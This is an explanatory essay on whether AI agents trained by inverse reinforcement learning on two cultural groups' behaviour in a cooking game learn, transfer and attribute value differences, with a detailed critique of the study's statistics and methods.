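# Can AI agents learn the value differences between human groups from behaviour, and apply them to new tasks?

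## What would it mean for an AI agent to learn a group's values?

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of some aim, whether it moves a figure through a video game or handles a customer's complaint. Developers usually set the aim once, for everyone who will use the product. In a smaller line of research, researchers record how the members of one community behave, train an agent on the records, and check whether it then acts as that community does. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, trained one agent on Latino players of a cooking game and another on White players, and the agents differed in generosity in the same direction as the two groups of players.

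The claim that such agents have learned their groups' values can mean several different things, and some are much easier to show than others.

### Why adapt to a community, and why not

The simplest reason for an agent to adapt to local values is that communities disagree about how to behave. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) give fairness as an example in *Societal and technological progress*: some people understand it as equal shares, some as shares according to need or effort, and some as respect for an established hierarchy. Manners also vary, with blunt speech counting as honesty in one place and as an insult in another, so an agent that knows only one set of manners will seem rude or obtuse elsewhere.

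Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind but are not writing on its behalf, also make a more ambitious argument. Much thinking about AI safety assumes that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would converge on a single ethics. They consider this assumption unnecessary and doubtful, and point to disagreements that persist despite education and debate. If they are right, there is no universal code to discover, and anyone who writes one imposes a local code on everyone else. Their main disagreement with universalists is over whether such a code exists. The modest argument does not depend on the answer, since even a firm universalist can want an agent that can tell when bluntness offends.

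Developers commonly tune language models (systems that produce text after training on huge amounts of it) towards the outputs that human raters prefer. Another complaint, made by Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, is that this fits a model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Rajesh Rao, the senior author of the cooking-game study, draws the practical conclusion in the University of Washington's announcement of it: "We shouldn't hard code a universal set of values into AI systems".

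The main objection is that an agent that learns from people's behaviour will learn the bad along with the good. Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, cites the Mbuti, who think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders. An agent trained on their behaviour would learn both rules. Oliveira and colleagues concede that their method could absorb stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination, much as children acquire racial biases from the adults around them. They propose filtering the agent's inputs and its actions.

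Filters are sensible, but they need a standard that comes from outside the behaviour they inspect. Oliveira and colleagues look to the law and to the principles of the wider society. Leibo and colleagues likewise want communities to shape their own systems only within "broader societal constraints". Both therefore keep some common code, but how much it should contain and who should write it remain in dispute. These questions become hard when one community's norm affects someone outside it, as in Leibo and colleagues' example of a religious baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding.

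A developer who wants to adapt an agent to a community has to decide who belongs to it before any learning starts, which is difficult because most people belong to several groups at once. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) criticises tests of language models that treat each country as one uniform culture; one of these tests puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) argues that this kind of grouping produces static stereotypes.

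### Values, norms and behaviour

Behaviour data are records of what people did or chose, as opposed to what they say they care about. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) defines values as abstract guiding principles, such as equality and helpfulness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes a norm as a group's rule about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, kept in place by social pressure. The same entry defines culture as information, including skills, beliefs and norms, that passes between people through behaviour rather than genes. By that definition, a difference between two groups is cultural only if people learned it from one another.

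A diner who leaves a 20 per cent tip may want the waiter to have more money. She may instead be following a norm, because she expects her friends to disapprove if she leaves nothing. Or she may eat there every week and want good service next time. The recorded tip is the same in all three cases, so an observer can tell the motives apart only when the circumstances change. If she ate in a foreign city, where nobody she knew was watching and she would never return, only the first motive would still give her much reason to tip.

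The same value can also lead to different acts. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which a given value mattered. The typical examples differed between the countries. In a second study, however, participants could match examples from another country to the right value, so they understood the values in similar ways but thought of different behaviours. Anyone who infers values from behaviour can therefore miss a real difference in values between groups, or see one that isn't there.

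### How an agent gets from behaviour to action

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Its reward function gives each situation a number, and the agent acts to make the total as high as it can. Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every minute on the road and five for every toll gate. It would lose 25 points on a 20-minute route with one toll and 23 on a 23-minute route without tolls, so it takes the slower route. The rule for deducting points is its reward function, and the resulting list of turns is its policy.

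In reinforcement learning, developers decide how much reward each outcome earns, and the agent finds a good policy by trial and error. The University of Washington gives the example of a tennis robot that earns reward when it scores a point. This works well when somebody can say what counts as success, as in tennis, but there is no agreed rule for scoring generosity.

Two other methods begin with a demonstration. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of an expert who shows a robot some routes through a city without telling it what makes a route good. Imitation learning copies the expert's actions, such as turning right at a particular junction. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's routes, such as one that heavily penalises tolls. If the city then closes the junction, the robot can't use the copied turn,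 but it can still use the reward function to rank the roads that remain open.

This makes IRL attractive to anyone who wants to learn values and not just habits. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, draw the same contrast between a copied policy, which stays tied to the setting in which it arose, and a reward function, which can "in principle" carry over to new ones. The qualification matters because several reward functions can fit the same routes. An expert who never takes the toll road may hate tolls or may like the river view on the other road. So a number in a learned reward function is at best a candidate for a value, because it steers the agent's choices but may not match what motivated the people.

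With language models, researchers mostly use two other techniques, fine-tuning and persona prompts. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a chosen dataset, such as one population's survey answers, and so changes the model itself. Rao suggests that a company could fine-tune a model on one culture's behaviour before releasing it there. A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person with a given description, without changing the model. For example, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses descriptions such as "a person that identifies as female" or a person born and raised in Germany. Any group difference that appears must already have been in the model, because the prompt gives it no new behaviour to learn from.

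Small changes in such an instruction can change the task. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) distinguishes between telling a model that its user comes from a country, asking it to answer as a person from that country, and asking it to predict how such a person would answer. The form of the reply also matters. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment* (Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 72 survey questions as someone from one of four countries. For China, the similarity between its answers and the real ones was 0.60 when it had to name an option outright and 0.68 when it reasoned first. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the score rose in all four countries.

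### What a difference between groups looks like

Suppose diners in one town tip more on average than diners in another. Tips vary within each town, and the two ranges usually overlap a lot, so both towns usually have generous and mean tippers.

Researchers often express the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group (the standard deviation). Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, translate it into overlap, assuming bell-shaped distributions:

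| Cohen's *d* | Conventional label | Overlap between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | small | 92% |
| 0.5 | medium | 80% |
| 0.8 | large | 69% |

In their example, Yemenis reported more trust in science than Americans did. The difference (*d* = 0.51) was far too large to be due to chance, yet the two groups shared 80 per cent of their responses. For the two towns, a *d* of 0.5 would mean that a random diner from the more generous town tips more than a random diner from the other about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if the towns did not differ. According to research that Hanel and colleagues cite, people's country accounts for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in how individuals rate the importance of values.

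If half of a town's diners tip 20 per cent and the other half tip nothing, an agent that always tips the average, 10 per cent, behaves like none of them. An agent that randomly tips 20 per cent on half its visits and nothing on the rest would match the town's distribution, which Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing instead of averages, but it still would not behave like any individual diner. The objection to a universal code was that it reduces people to an average, and an agent trained on a group can do the same on a smaller scale.

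In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this flattening in seven language models, including GPT-5.1. They gave each model the age, education, occupation and similar details of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, and compared its answers with each person's own. The details improved the match for five models. But in 55 to 83 per cent of cases, those models' answers were closer to the centre of the person's demographic group than the person's own answers were. When they used the answers of another member of the same group instead of the model's, the figure was about 50 per cent.

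Some of that pull is unavoidable, because someone who knows only a stranger's age and schooling will guess best by staying near the centre. But in one of the other two models, the profile made the answers match individuals less well, and they still fell closer to the centre for 69 per cent of people. Sensible guessing therefore cannot fully explain the pull.

### Three claims, and the evidence for each

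"The agent learned the group's values" can mean reproduction, where the agent shows the group difference in the task it trained on. To establish this, researchers need groups that differ in the task, agents trained separately on each group that differ in the same way, and evidence that the gap between the agents is not an accident of training. One good check is to shuffle all the diners into two random groups, train a new pair of agents, and measure how much they differ. Reproduction is weak evidence about values as such because, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge, plain copying would also give each group an agent with its average behaviour.

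Transfer is the claim that the difference also appears in situations where the agents had no training. In the weaker form, which Oliveira and colleagues call first-order generalisation, the task stays the same but its details change. For example, the tipping agents visit a restaurant with a different menu and larger bills, and everything in their reward functions (the bill, the waiter, the money left over) still means what it meant before. In the stronger form, which they call second-order generalisation, the agents face a different task, such as deciding whether to return a lost wallet. This task has no waiter or bill, so something has to determine which parts of the old situation correspond to which parts of the new one. If the researchers specify this by hand, the result partly reflects their choices rather than what the agents learned.

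Agents can clearly pass the stronger test without behaving like the people they learned from. Suppose the agent from the generous town returns more wallets than the other agent. The difference has carried over to the new task, but the townspeople themselves may well not return more wallets. Transfer is faithful only if the agents match the people, which can only be checked by measuring people in the new task. For example, according to research that Hanel and colleagues review, equality in general matters no less to Turks than to other Europeans, yet Turks show weaker support for equality between the sexes. An agent that learned a high regard for equality from Turkish behaviour in some other domain, and applied it consistently to relations between men and women, would misrepresent the people it learned from.

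Finally, attribution is the claim that the difference comes from culture and not from something else that separates the samples. The agents can't provide evidence for this, because the training algorithm receives only two sets of records, and the researchers chose the labels. If the diners in one town happened to be older, or all came on a Saturday night, the agents would reproduce the resulting difference just as well, and might also transfer it to new tasks. Evidence for attribution has to come from studying the people, either by comparing diners who are alike in age, income and occasion but grew up with different customs, or by showing that tipping habits pass from one person to another.

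## Did agents trained on two groups' play in a cooking game learn the difference between them?

Agents have to reproduce their group's behaviour in the training task before they can carry it over to another. To test whether they do, Oliveira and colleagues used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook against the clock. The task let people give something up to help somebody else, without asking them what they thought about helping. The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, a word they use for anyone born in Latin America or with ancestors from there.

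The researchers expected the Latino players to share more. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Joseph (2025) traces this expectation to research on toddlers by two of them, Andrew Meltzoff and Rodolfo Cortes Barragan, who found unusual generosity among children raised in Latino American culture. Other psychologists had described Latinos as more inclined than White Americans to put the group's welfare ahead of personal achievement.

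### The game

Two chefs work in neighbouring kitchens. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot on the stove, collects the soup in a bowl and takes it to the customers. Each delivery adds 10 points to that chef's own score, and a round lasts 60 seconds. In the left kitchen the onions are close to the stove, while the chef on the right has to walk much further for them. The kitchens are connected by a single square, the "cooperation bridge". The chef on the left can leave an onion there for the chef on the right, but this takes time the left chef could spend making another soup.

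Each participant played the first and third rounds in the left-hand kitchen, with the short walk. The chef on the right was a bot, though the participants did not know this. Whenever the bot walked past the bridge empty-handed, an exclamation mark appeared as a call for help. In the second round, the participants moved to the right-hand kitchen, where they could use help themselves. A random half played with a bot that left onions on the bridge, and the other half played with a bot that never did.

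The measure of generosity was the number of onions a player shared for each soup delivered. Sharing lowered a player's score but not their pay, because everyone received a flat payment. People may have shared for different reasons. One player may have thought the layout unfair, and another may have assumed that players were supposed to use the bridge because the game included one. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they recorded players' actions but did not examine their beliefs or intentions towards the other chef.

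### What the players did

In Round 1, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup, and White players shared 0.14. If the two populations were equally generous, a gap at least this large would appear in fewer than one in a thousand samples (analysis of variance, *F* = 11.81).

The gap of 0.10 between the groups' averages is small compared with the differences between individual players. The standard deviation was 0.28 among Latino players and 0.21 among White players, in both cases larger than the group's average. The combined standard deviation is about 0.24, which makes Cohen's *d* (the gap divided by that figure) about 0.42. If sharing followed a bell curve in each group, the two groups would overlap by about 83 per cent, and a random Latino player would share more than a random White player about 62 times in 100.

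Those two figures are rough, because sharing can't have followed a bell curve. Players can't share a negative amount, so a standard deviation larger than the average implies that many players shared little or nothing and some shared a lot.

The *F* value supports the same conclusion. Dividing it by itself plus 298 (the number of players minus the number of groups) gives 0.038, so about 4 per cent of the variation in sharing lay between the groups and the rest lay within them. Knowing a player's group would therefore help very little in guessing how much that player would share. Hanel and colleagues found that people interpret research results more accurately, on average, when they see the similarities between groups as well as the difference in means. The difference in means here is very unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but with this many players and this much spread, it could plausibly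 be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.16 onions per soup in the wider populations.

The difference between the groups was statistically significant only in Round 1. Round 2 could not test it, because players were in a position to receive onions rather than share them, and the researchers counted how many they collected. In Round 3, the difference was too small to rule out chance. This doesn't show that the difference had disappeared, because half the players had by then met a helpful bot, which led them to share about twice as many onions per soup as they had in Round 1 (*F* = 26.89). Players who had met the selfish bot shared about as much as before (*F* = 0.61, well within chance).

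The experiment assigned people to bots at random, so it gives good evidence that receiving help made them share more. It can't give the same kind of evidence about the effect of group membership, because group membership can't be assigned at random. The two samples also had different proportions of men and women.

One minute of help from an apparent stranger roughly doubled sharing, while the two groups' averages differed by a factor of 1.7. This makes it hard to infer a group's values from its behaviour in the game. Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents only on Round 1. Data from Round 3 would have shown many of the same people sharing noticeably more, although their values had presumably not changed in two minutes.

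### Turning choices into rewards

The agents learned through a form of inverse reinforcement learning that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) developed in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to model drivers' choice of route. The method assumes that people don't always take the best option but take better options more often. The probability of a course of action rises exponentially with its reward.

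An invented game with a single choice shows what follows from this. A player holding an onion can either share it, for a reward *S*, or cook it, for a reward *C*. The probability of sharing is then

*P*(share) = exp(*S*) / (exp(*S*) + exp(*C*))

and rearranging this gives

*S* − *C* = ln( *P*(share) / *P*(cook) ).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of sharing. A group that shares 10 per cent of its onions has log-odds of ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20, and a group that shares 20 per cent has log-odds of ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.39. Both numbers are negative because both groups cook more onions than they share, and the second is higher because that group shares more.

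In a game this simple, the reward is the sharing rate on a different scale. A reward of −2.20 corresponds to a sharing rate of 10 per cent and contains no other information about the group. It would be the same whether every member shared one onion in ten, or a tenth of the members shared all their onions and the rest shared none.

A computer can find *S* − *C* by repeated correction. If it starts by assuming that sharing and cooking are equally rewarding, so that *S* − *C* is 0, it predicts that the first group shares half its onions. The group actually shares 10 per cent, so the prediction is too high by 0.40, and the computer lowers *S* − *C* by that amount, to −0.40. The prediction falls to 40 per cent, which is still too high by 0.30, so the computer lowers *S* − *C* to −0.70, and the prediction falls to 33 per cent. The corrections shrink towards zero as *S* − *C* approaches −2.20,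 where the prediction matches the recorded 10 per cent.

In the real game, a player makes a series of choices while carrying an onion somewhere. Ziebart and colleagues give each situation along a route a reward and add up the rewards. In their model, a route with a higher total is exponentially more probable. Many patterns of behaviour would match the records on the features that the researchers measure, such as how often an onion ends up on the bridge. Ziebart and colleagues pick the pattern with the greatest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread one, on the grounds that it adds no preferences beyond those that the records require. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* presents the resulting calculation as a maximum-likelihood fit, which finds the rewards that make the observed behaviour most probable.

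In the 2008 method, the reward of a situation is a weighted sum of its features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the sum with a neural network, so how much one feature adds to the reward can depend on the others. For example, holding an onion might add more reward beside the bridge than beside the stove. Oliveira and colleagues adapted this version.

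### How the agents trained

Training repeats a cycle:

1. The software describes each moment of the game with 18 numbers. Six give the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove. Four show which way the chef is facing, and four show whether the chef is carrying an onion along the shortest path to the stove, and how far along it. The remaining four are yes-or-no entries for an onion on the bridge, onions in the pot, an onion in the chef's hands and an onion in the other chef's hands.
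2. A small neural network, with one hidden layer of 200 units, converts the 18 numbers into a single reward.
3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), looks for a policy that earns as much of this reward as possible.
4. The software works out how often that policy would lead the agent into each situation. These are its expected visitation counts.
5. It subtracts them from the visitation counts in the human records.
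6. It adjusts the network so that situations which people reached more often than the agent earn more reward, and situations which the agent reached more often earn less. Then the cycle begins again.

The last two steps apply the correction from the one-choice game to every situation at once. Suppose people left 20 per cent of their onions on the bridge and the current policy leaves 5 per cent. The subtraction gives a positive number for situations with an onion on the bridge, so the network raises the reward for those situations, and the next policy goes to the bridge more often. None of the 18 numbers describes the player, so an agent can learn a group difference only from the records it trains on.

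Wulfmeier and colleagues calculated a policy that follows the exponential rule, under which the agent sometimes takes the less rewarding option. PPO instead searches for the policy that gets the most reward. In the one-choice game, an agent that always took the more rewarding option would cook every onion, whether its reward for sharing was the first group's −2.20 or the second group's −1.39. The two groups' agents would therefore behave the same way despite their different rewards. In practice, policies trained with PPO usually keep some randomness, but how much depends on the settings, so the learned reward for sharing does not by itself determine how often the agent will share.

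Oliveira and colleagues chose the features by hand and adjusted them partly in response to training results. This is normal when developing a learning system, but it is unclear how much the outcome depends on the final list of features. Training also used weight decay, a setting that steadily pulls the network's weights towards zero, so the size of the learned rewards reflects that setting as well as the players' behaviour.

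### The records behind the agents

Oliveira and colleagues did not train the agents on whole games. They cut Round 1 into short traces, each of which starts when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it either on the bridge or in the pot. They also removed the moments when the player stood still. This left 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge, and they sorted these into four overlapping datasets:

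| Agent | Traces it trained on |
|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | the 2,482 that ended at the player's own pot |
| White | all traces by White players |
| Latino | all traces by Latino players |
| Fully altruistic | the 476 that ended at the bridge |

Each group's dataset therefore mixes traces of onions going to the pot with traces of onions going to the bridge. The two datasets may also differ in other ways, such as the paths that players took, but the proportion of bridge traces is the difference that bears on altruism. Of the other two agents, one trained only on pot traces and the other only on bridge traces, to show the two extremes.

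The datasets pool the players' traces, so someone who moves many onions counts for more than someone who moves few. If Ana shares 6 of her 12 onions and Ben shares none of his 4, the average of their sharing rates is 25 per cent, but they share 37.5 per cent of their pooled onions. The published comparison of the groups averages over players, while the agents learned from the pooled traces. If fast players share a larger or smaller fraction of their onions than slow ones, the published averages can differ from the sharing rates in the agents' training data.

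The published numbers are hard to reconcile. At three onions to a soup, the 2,482 onions that went into players' own pots could have made at most 827 soups. Players gave away 476 onions, which is at least about 0.58 per soup. But the reported averages, 0.24 for the Latino players and 0.14 for the White players, work out to only about 0.18 across everyone. Some players may have given away all their onions and delivered no soup. They would have no onions-per-soup figure, so the average would leave them out or count them as zero. Or the measure may really have been the share of onions that a player gave away, since 476 of the 2,958 onions in total is 16 per cent, which is close to 0.18. Oliveira and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. It doesn't overturn the group difference, but it means the human averages may be a poor guide to the behaviour in the training data.

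### What the two agents learned

To compare the four agents, Oliveira and colleagues devised a sharing ratio. They take a trajectory in which someone carries an onion to the bridge, compute the learned reward at each step, rescale the rewards to run from 0 to 1, and average them over the steps. For a trajectory τ with *n* steps and a learned reward function *rf*, the average reward is

ART(τ, *rf*) = (1/*n*) × Σ norm(*rf*(*t*)), summed over the steps *t* = 1 to *n*.

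They do the same for a trajectory in which the onion goes into the pot, and divide the first average by the second:

sharing ratio = ART(sharing) / ART(cooking).

If the rescaled rewards were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on the way to the bridge and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 on the way to the pot, the averages would be 0.3 and 0.6, giving a ratio of 0.5. The average reward for a step towards sharing would then be half that for a step towards cooking.

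The ratios were in the expected order. The non-altruistic agent had the lowest, followed by the agent trained on White players, the agent trained on Latino players and the fully altruistic agent. Even the two extreme agents did not reach 0 or 1, because the two kinds of trajectory share features. For instance, a chef holds an onion on the way to either the bridge or the stove.

The ratio is an odd measure of altruism in some ways. Because it averages over steps, a long walk to the bridge can score as well as a short one, even though it takes the helper more time. More importantly, the ratio compares rewards rather than actions, so it does not count how many onions an agent gave away. It is also unclear whose trajectories were used. The article's text describes them as extracts from the human records, but a figure caption attributes them to the trained agents.

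The University of Washington (2025) announced that the agent trained on Latino data "gave away more onions than the other agent". Meltzoff likewise told Joseph that when the agents played the game after training, the ones trained on Latino and altruistic data were more generous. That may well be true, but the research article gives no count of onions for any agent in the original kitchen. Its supplement shows one example from each group's agent: the Latino-trained agent puts an onion on the bridge, and the White-trained agent takes one to the pot. Players in both groups did both of these things, so one example from each agent can't establish a difference in how often the agents do them.

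Oliveira and colleagues also looked at which features earned the reward. Both groups' agents put a high value on onions in the pot, as anyone trying to make soup would. They differed on two features connected with helping. The agent trained on Latino players gave a higher reward to an onion on the bridge, and also to an onion in the other chef's hands. For the second of these, the article gives values on a scale where onions in the agent's own pot always earn 1:

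| Agent trained on | Reward when the other chef has an onion |
|---|---|
| Bridge traces only | 1 |
| Latino players | 0.27 |
| White players | 0.08 |
| Pot traces only | 0 |

These numbers are not on the same scale as behaviour, so they don't show that Latino players care more than three times as much as White players about whether the other chef has an onion. In the one-choice game, twice as much sharing moved the reward from −2.20 to −1.39, which is not a doubling. A neural network of this kind also has no fixed value for each feature, because the effect of one can depend on the rest, and Oliveira and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at a single value.

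An onion in the other chef's hands is also an indirect sign of generosity. A trace ends when the player drops the onion on the bridge, before the other chef, a bot, can pick it up. Any onion the bot holds during a trace must therefore have come from its own store or from an earlier gift. The feature may still track generosity, since a bot that receives many gifts will spend more time holding onions. An onion on the bridge is more direct evidence of help, and the Latino-trained agent also had the higher reward for that feature.

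### How good is the evidence for reproduction?

There is good reason to expect this method to reproduce the difference, because the algorithm shrinks the gap between what the agent does and what the people did. An agent whose training succeeds will therefore end up close to its group's average. Ziebart and colleagues show that in their version, where reward is a weighted sum of features, the fitted agent matches the demonstrators' average features exactly, "regardless of the actual reward weights" the people were trying to satisfy. Reproducing the difference is thus a sign that the training worked, but an agent can do it with a reward function that has little to do with anyone's motives.

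The neural-network version lacks that assurance. Training may stop at different reward functions depending on the network's starting weights, and PPO's trial and error adds more randomness. Two agents trained on identical data can therefore differ somewhat, and a fair test has to show that the gap between the Latino-trained and White-trained agents is larger than the gap this randomness alone would produce. Oliveira and colleagues describe four reward functions, one for each dataset, and report no repeated training runs. If the gap between the two agents were only training noise, the Latino-trained agent would still have come out ahead half the time. The learned values for the bridge and for the other chef's onion point in the same direction, but they come from the same two networks, so they add less evidence than separate runs would. By contrast, when Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced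 the method, they ran all their tests several times, on artificial data with known rewards.

Oliveira and colleagues also don't report a comparison with shuffled group labels. This test would have to shuffle players rather than individual traces, because one person's traces resemble each other. Agents trained on shuffled groups would still differ, since random groups are never identical. Given the spread among players, random groups of 110 and 190 would typically differ by about 0.03 onions per soup, and by 0.06 or more in about one split in twenty. The real gap was 0.10, so the real pair of agents should stand out unless training noise hides the difference. The code and data are public, so other researchers could run this check.

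It is also unclear how closely the agents' behaviour matched the players'. Oliveira and colleagues say they judged each reward function by the mean squared error between its policy's trajectories and the players', but they do not report the errors. The four sharing ratios fall in the order we would expect if the agents had reproduced each group's behaviour, but that order can't show whether the Latino-trained agent shares as often as Latino players do, or half or twice as often.

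The agents probably reproduced the difference between the groups. In Round 1, the human groups differed by much more than chance would explain, the algorithm directly targets the frequencies in which they differ, and the agents differed in the same direction as the groups. But the published test compared only one pair of agents, so this conclusion rests mostly on how the method works.

The team's description of the result became more modest in most respects between the preprint and the published paper. The subtitle of the 2023 preprint, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, referred to learning "human value systems", and the preprint presented the work as, "to our knowledge, the first demonstration" that agents could potentially keep learning values and norms from people. The published title omits "moral machines" and refers to "altruistic cultural values", and the abstract calls the work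 a "proof-of-concept demonstration". The abstract also omits the word "continually", which is sensible because each agent learned from a fixed set of records. However, it makes a stronger claim about whether agents can acquire the ability to learn values, changing the preprint's "could potentially" to "can".

A simpler method would probably have reproduced the difference too. *Behavioural cloning*, the most direct kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to take the same action that the player took in each recorded situation. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the resulting policy closely approximates the demonstrated behaviour. In the original kitchen, even an agent that chose at random, taking each onion to the bridge with the same probability as its group, would share at the group's rate without a reward function. Oliveira and colleagues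 accept that copying would have given a similar result here, and they see the advantage of a reward function in situations that the players never faced.

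## Did the learned difference carry over to new kitchens and a donation task?

All the training data came from one kitchen, so testing transfer required situations the players had never faced. Oliveira and colleagues tested the weaker form of transfer by rearranging the kitchen in six ways, and the stronger form with a new task about giving away money. The Latino-trained agent came out as more generous than the White-trained agent in every test. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers scored reward functions rather than actions in the kitchen tests, and they decided for the agents what corresponded to an onion in the money task.

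### Six new kitchens

The researchers moved the player, the onion store and the counters to vary how much effort it takes to help. In the original kitchen and the first three new ones, a chef needs fewer steps to put an onion on the bridge than to put it in the pot. The bridge takes more steps than the pot in the fourth and sixth new kitchens, and about the same number in the fifth. Helping is a sacrifice even where the bridge is close, because an onion on the bridge adds nothing to the helper's own soup.

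The researchers kept the reward functions unchanged and calculated each agent's sharing ratio in six new kitchens. The ratio is the average reward per step on the way to the bridge, divided by the average reward per step on the way to the pot. The Latino-trained agent had the higher ratio in all six. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the kitchens where helping took fewer steps than cooking.

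The ratio can change with distance even if the reward function stays the same, so the change doesn't show that the agents weighed the effort of helping and helped more when it took less. Suppose a reward function gives 0.2 for each step with an onion in hand and 0.8 for the step that puts it on the bridge. A two-step walk to the bridge then averages 0.5 per step, and a five-step walk averages 0.32. If the walk to the pot averages 0.5 in both kitchens, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.64.

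The ratio scores two given trajectories without requiring an agent to choose between them. Nobody played in the new kitchens, so the trajectories there must have come from the agents or the researchers, and Oliveira and colleagues do not explain which. An agent cooking in a new kitchen would also need a new policy, because a counter might now block its old route to the stove. Letting both agents play many rounds in each kitchen and counting the onions on the bridge would have been more informative, but the article reports no such count.

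The six results are also less independent than six separate experiments, because the same two neural networks produced them all. If one network gives more reward than the other for an onion on the bridge and for an onion in the other chef's hands, it will tend to have the higher ratio wherever the bridge is. Two networks that differed only by an accident of training could pass all six tests in the same way.

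Still, the networks had probably learned something about where onions end up, and not just which squares to stand on. Ten of the 18 numbers that describe each moment of the game concern the chef's position, either relative to the onion store, bridge and stove or along the path to the stove. A new kitchen produces combinations of these numbers that never occurred in training, and a neural network can give strange rewards to unfamiliar inputs. If the gap between the agents had depended on particular squares of the original floor, it could have vanished or reversed in the new kitchens, but it did neither.

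We don't know whether people would behave as the ratios suggest. Players might share much less when the bridge is far away, and the two groups might respond differently to the extra walk. We can't check either possibility from the average gap in the original kitchen, because every player there faced the same distances.

### A task about money

The first version of the work, the 2023 preprint *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, reported evidence of transfer only from the new kitchens. The researchers added the second test, "Keep or Donate", before publication. In it, an agent with a small income repeatedly decides whether to give money to a poorer character, the recipient.

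The agent starts with 5 units of money and the recipient with 2. At every step, each of them pays an expense of 1 unit (probability 0.8) or 2 units (probability 0.2). On paydays, which come every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units and the recipient receives 2. Both the interval and the size of the agent's pay are random, with all the options equally likely. At each step, the agent can either keep its balance or donate 1 unit. An episode lasts 100 steps.

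Money is tight for both characters under these rules. The agent earns an average of 10 units every 8 steps, or 1.25 per step, and spends an average of 1.2, so it can just about support itself. The recipient has the same expenses but earns only 0.25 per step, so without donations it will have no money most of the time. Even an agent that never donates runs out of money early on, because it starts with 5 units, spends at least 1 per step and waits six steps for its first pay.

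The agent's reward at each step is

reward = 1 × (I have money) + *w* × (the recipient has money) − 1 × (my balance has fallen to 0),

where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The number *w* is how much the recipient's having money is worth to the agent, compared with having money itself. It is the only thing that differs between the four agents:

| Agent | Weight on the recipient's having money (*w*) |
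|---|---|
| Fully altruistic | 1 |
| Latino-trained | 0.27 |
| White-trained | 0.08 |
| Non-altruistic | 0 |

Each agent then learned a policy through Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The software kept a table estimating how much reward would follow from each of the two actions at every combination of the two balances. After each step, it updated the relevant estimate based on what happened. The agent chose at random at first, but over 100,000 practice episodes it increasingly picked the action with the higher estimate, until it chose at random only one time in ten.

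In 100 test episodes, the Latino-trained agent donated at a larger fraction of steps than the White-trained agent. The researchers also ran the two extreme agents for reference. The non-altruistic agent gains nothing when the recipient has money, so it has no reason to donate, though it might still donate when losing a unit makes no difference to it. The fully altruistic agent gains as much when the recipient has money as when it has money itself, but it is penalized only when its own balance runs out, so even this agent has a reason to keep some money.

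The agents also donated more when they had a lot of money and when the recipient had little. Much of this apparent good judgment comes from how the researchers wrote the reward. The term for the recipient depends only on whether they have any money, so giving them a first unit adds the weight *w* to the agent's reward, while a tenth adds nothing extra at that step. An agent with this reward will favour a recipient who has no money, whichever group's data supplied the weight.

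In the supplement, Oliveira and colleagues repeated the test with 200-step episodes, and with the chance of a 2-unit expense set to 10 per cent and 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the agent's average expenses exceed its average pay, so it loses money even if it never donates. The Latino-trained agent still donated more, so the result does not depend on one particular budget. However, these checks and the 100 test episodes all used the same four weights, so they can't show whether new training runs in the kitchen would produce 0.27 and 0.08 again.

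### What was carried over

Nothing in the cooking game refers to money, so Oliveira and colleagues connected it to the donation task by treating "other agent has onion" as a case of "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" as a case of "I have the resource". They then reused the learned values as weights. They assume that an agent could recognise the relationship between onions and resources, but say that the association "was done by hand". They also warn that hand-chosen features can introduce bias.

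Only one number per group passed from the kitchen to the donation task, 0.27 for the Latino players and 0.08 for the White players. The donation task didn't use the neural network with its 18 inputs or the policy for moving around the kitchen. Anyone could get the same result by entering the two numbers into the donation program, without training an agent in the kitchen. The test shows that a weight learned in one task can serve as a setting in another, but not that an agent can recognize what sharing onions and donating money have in common, because the researchers supplied that abstraction.

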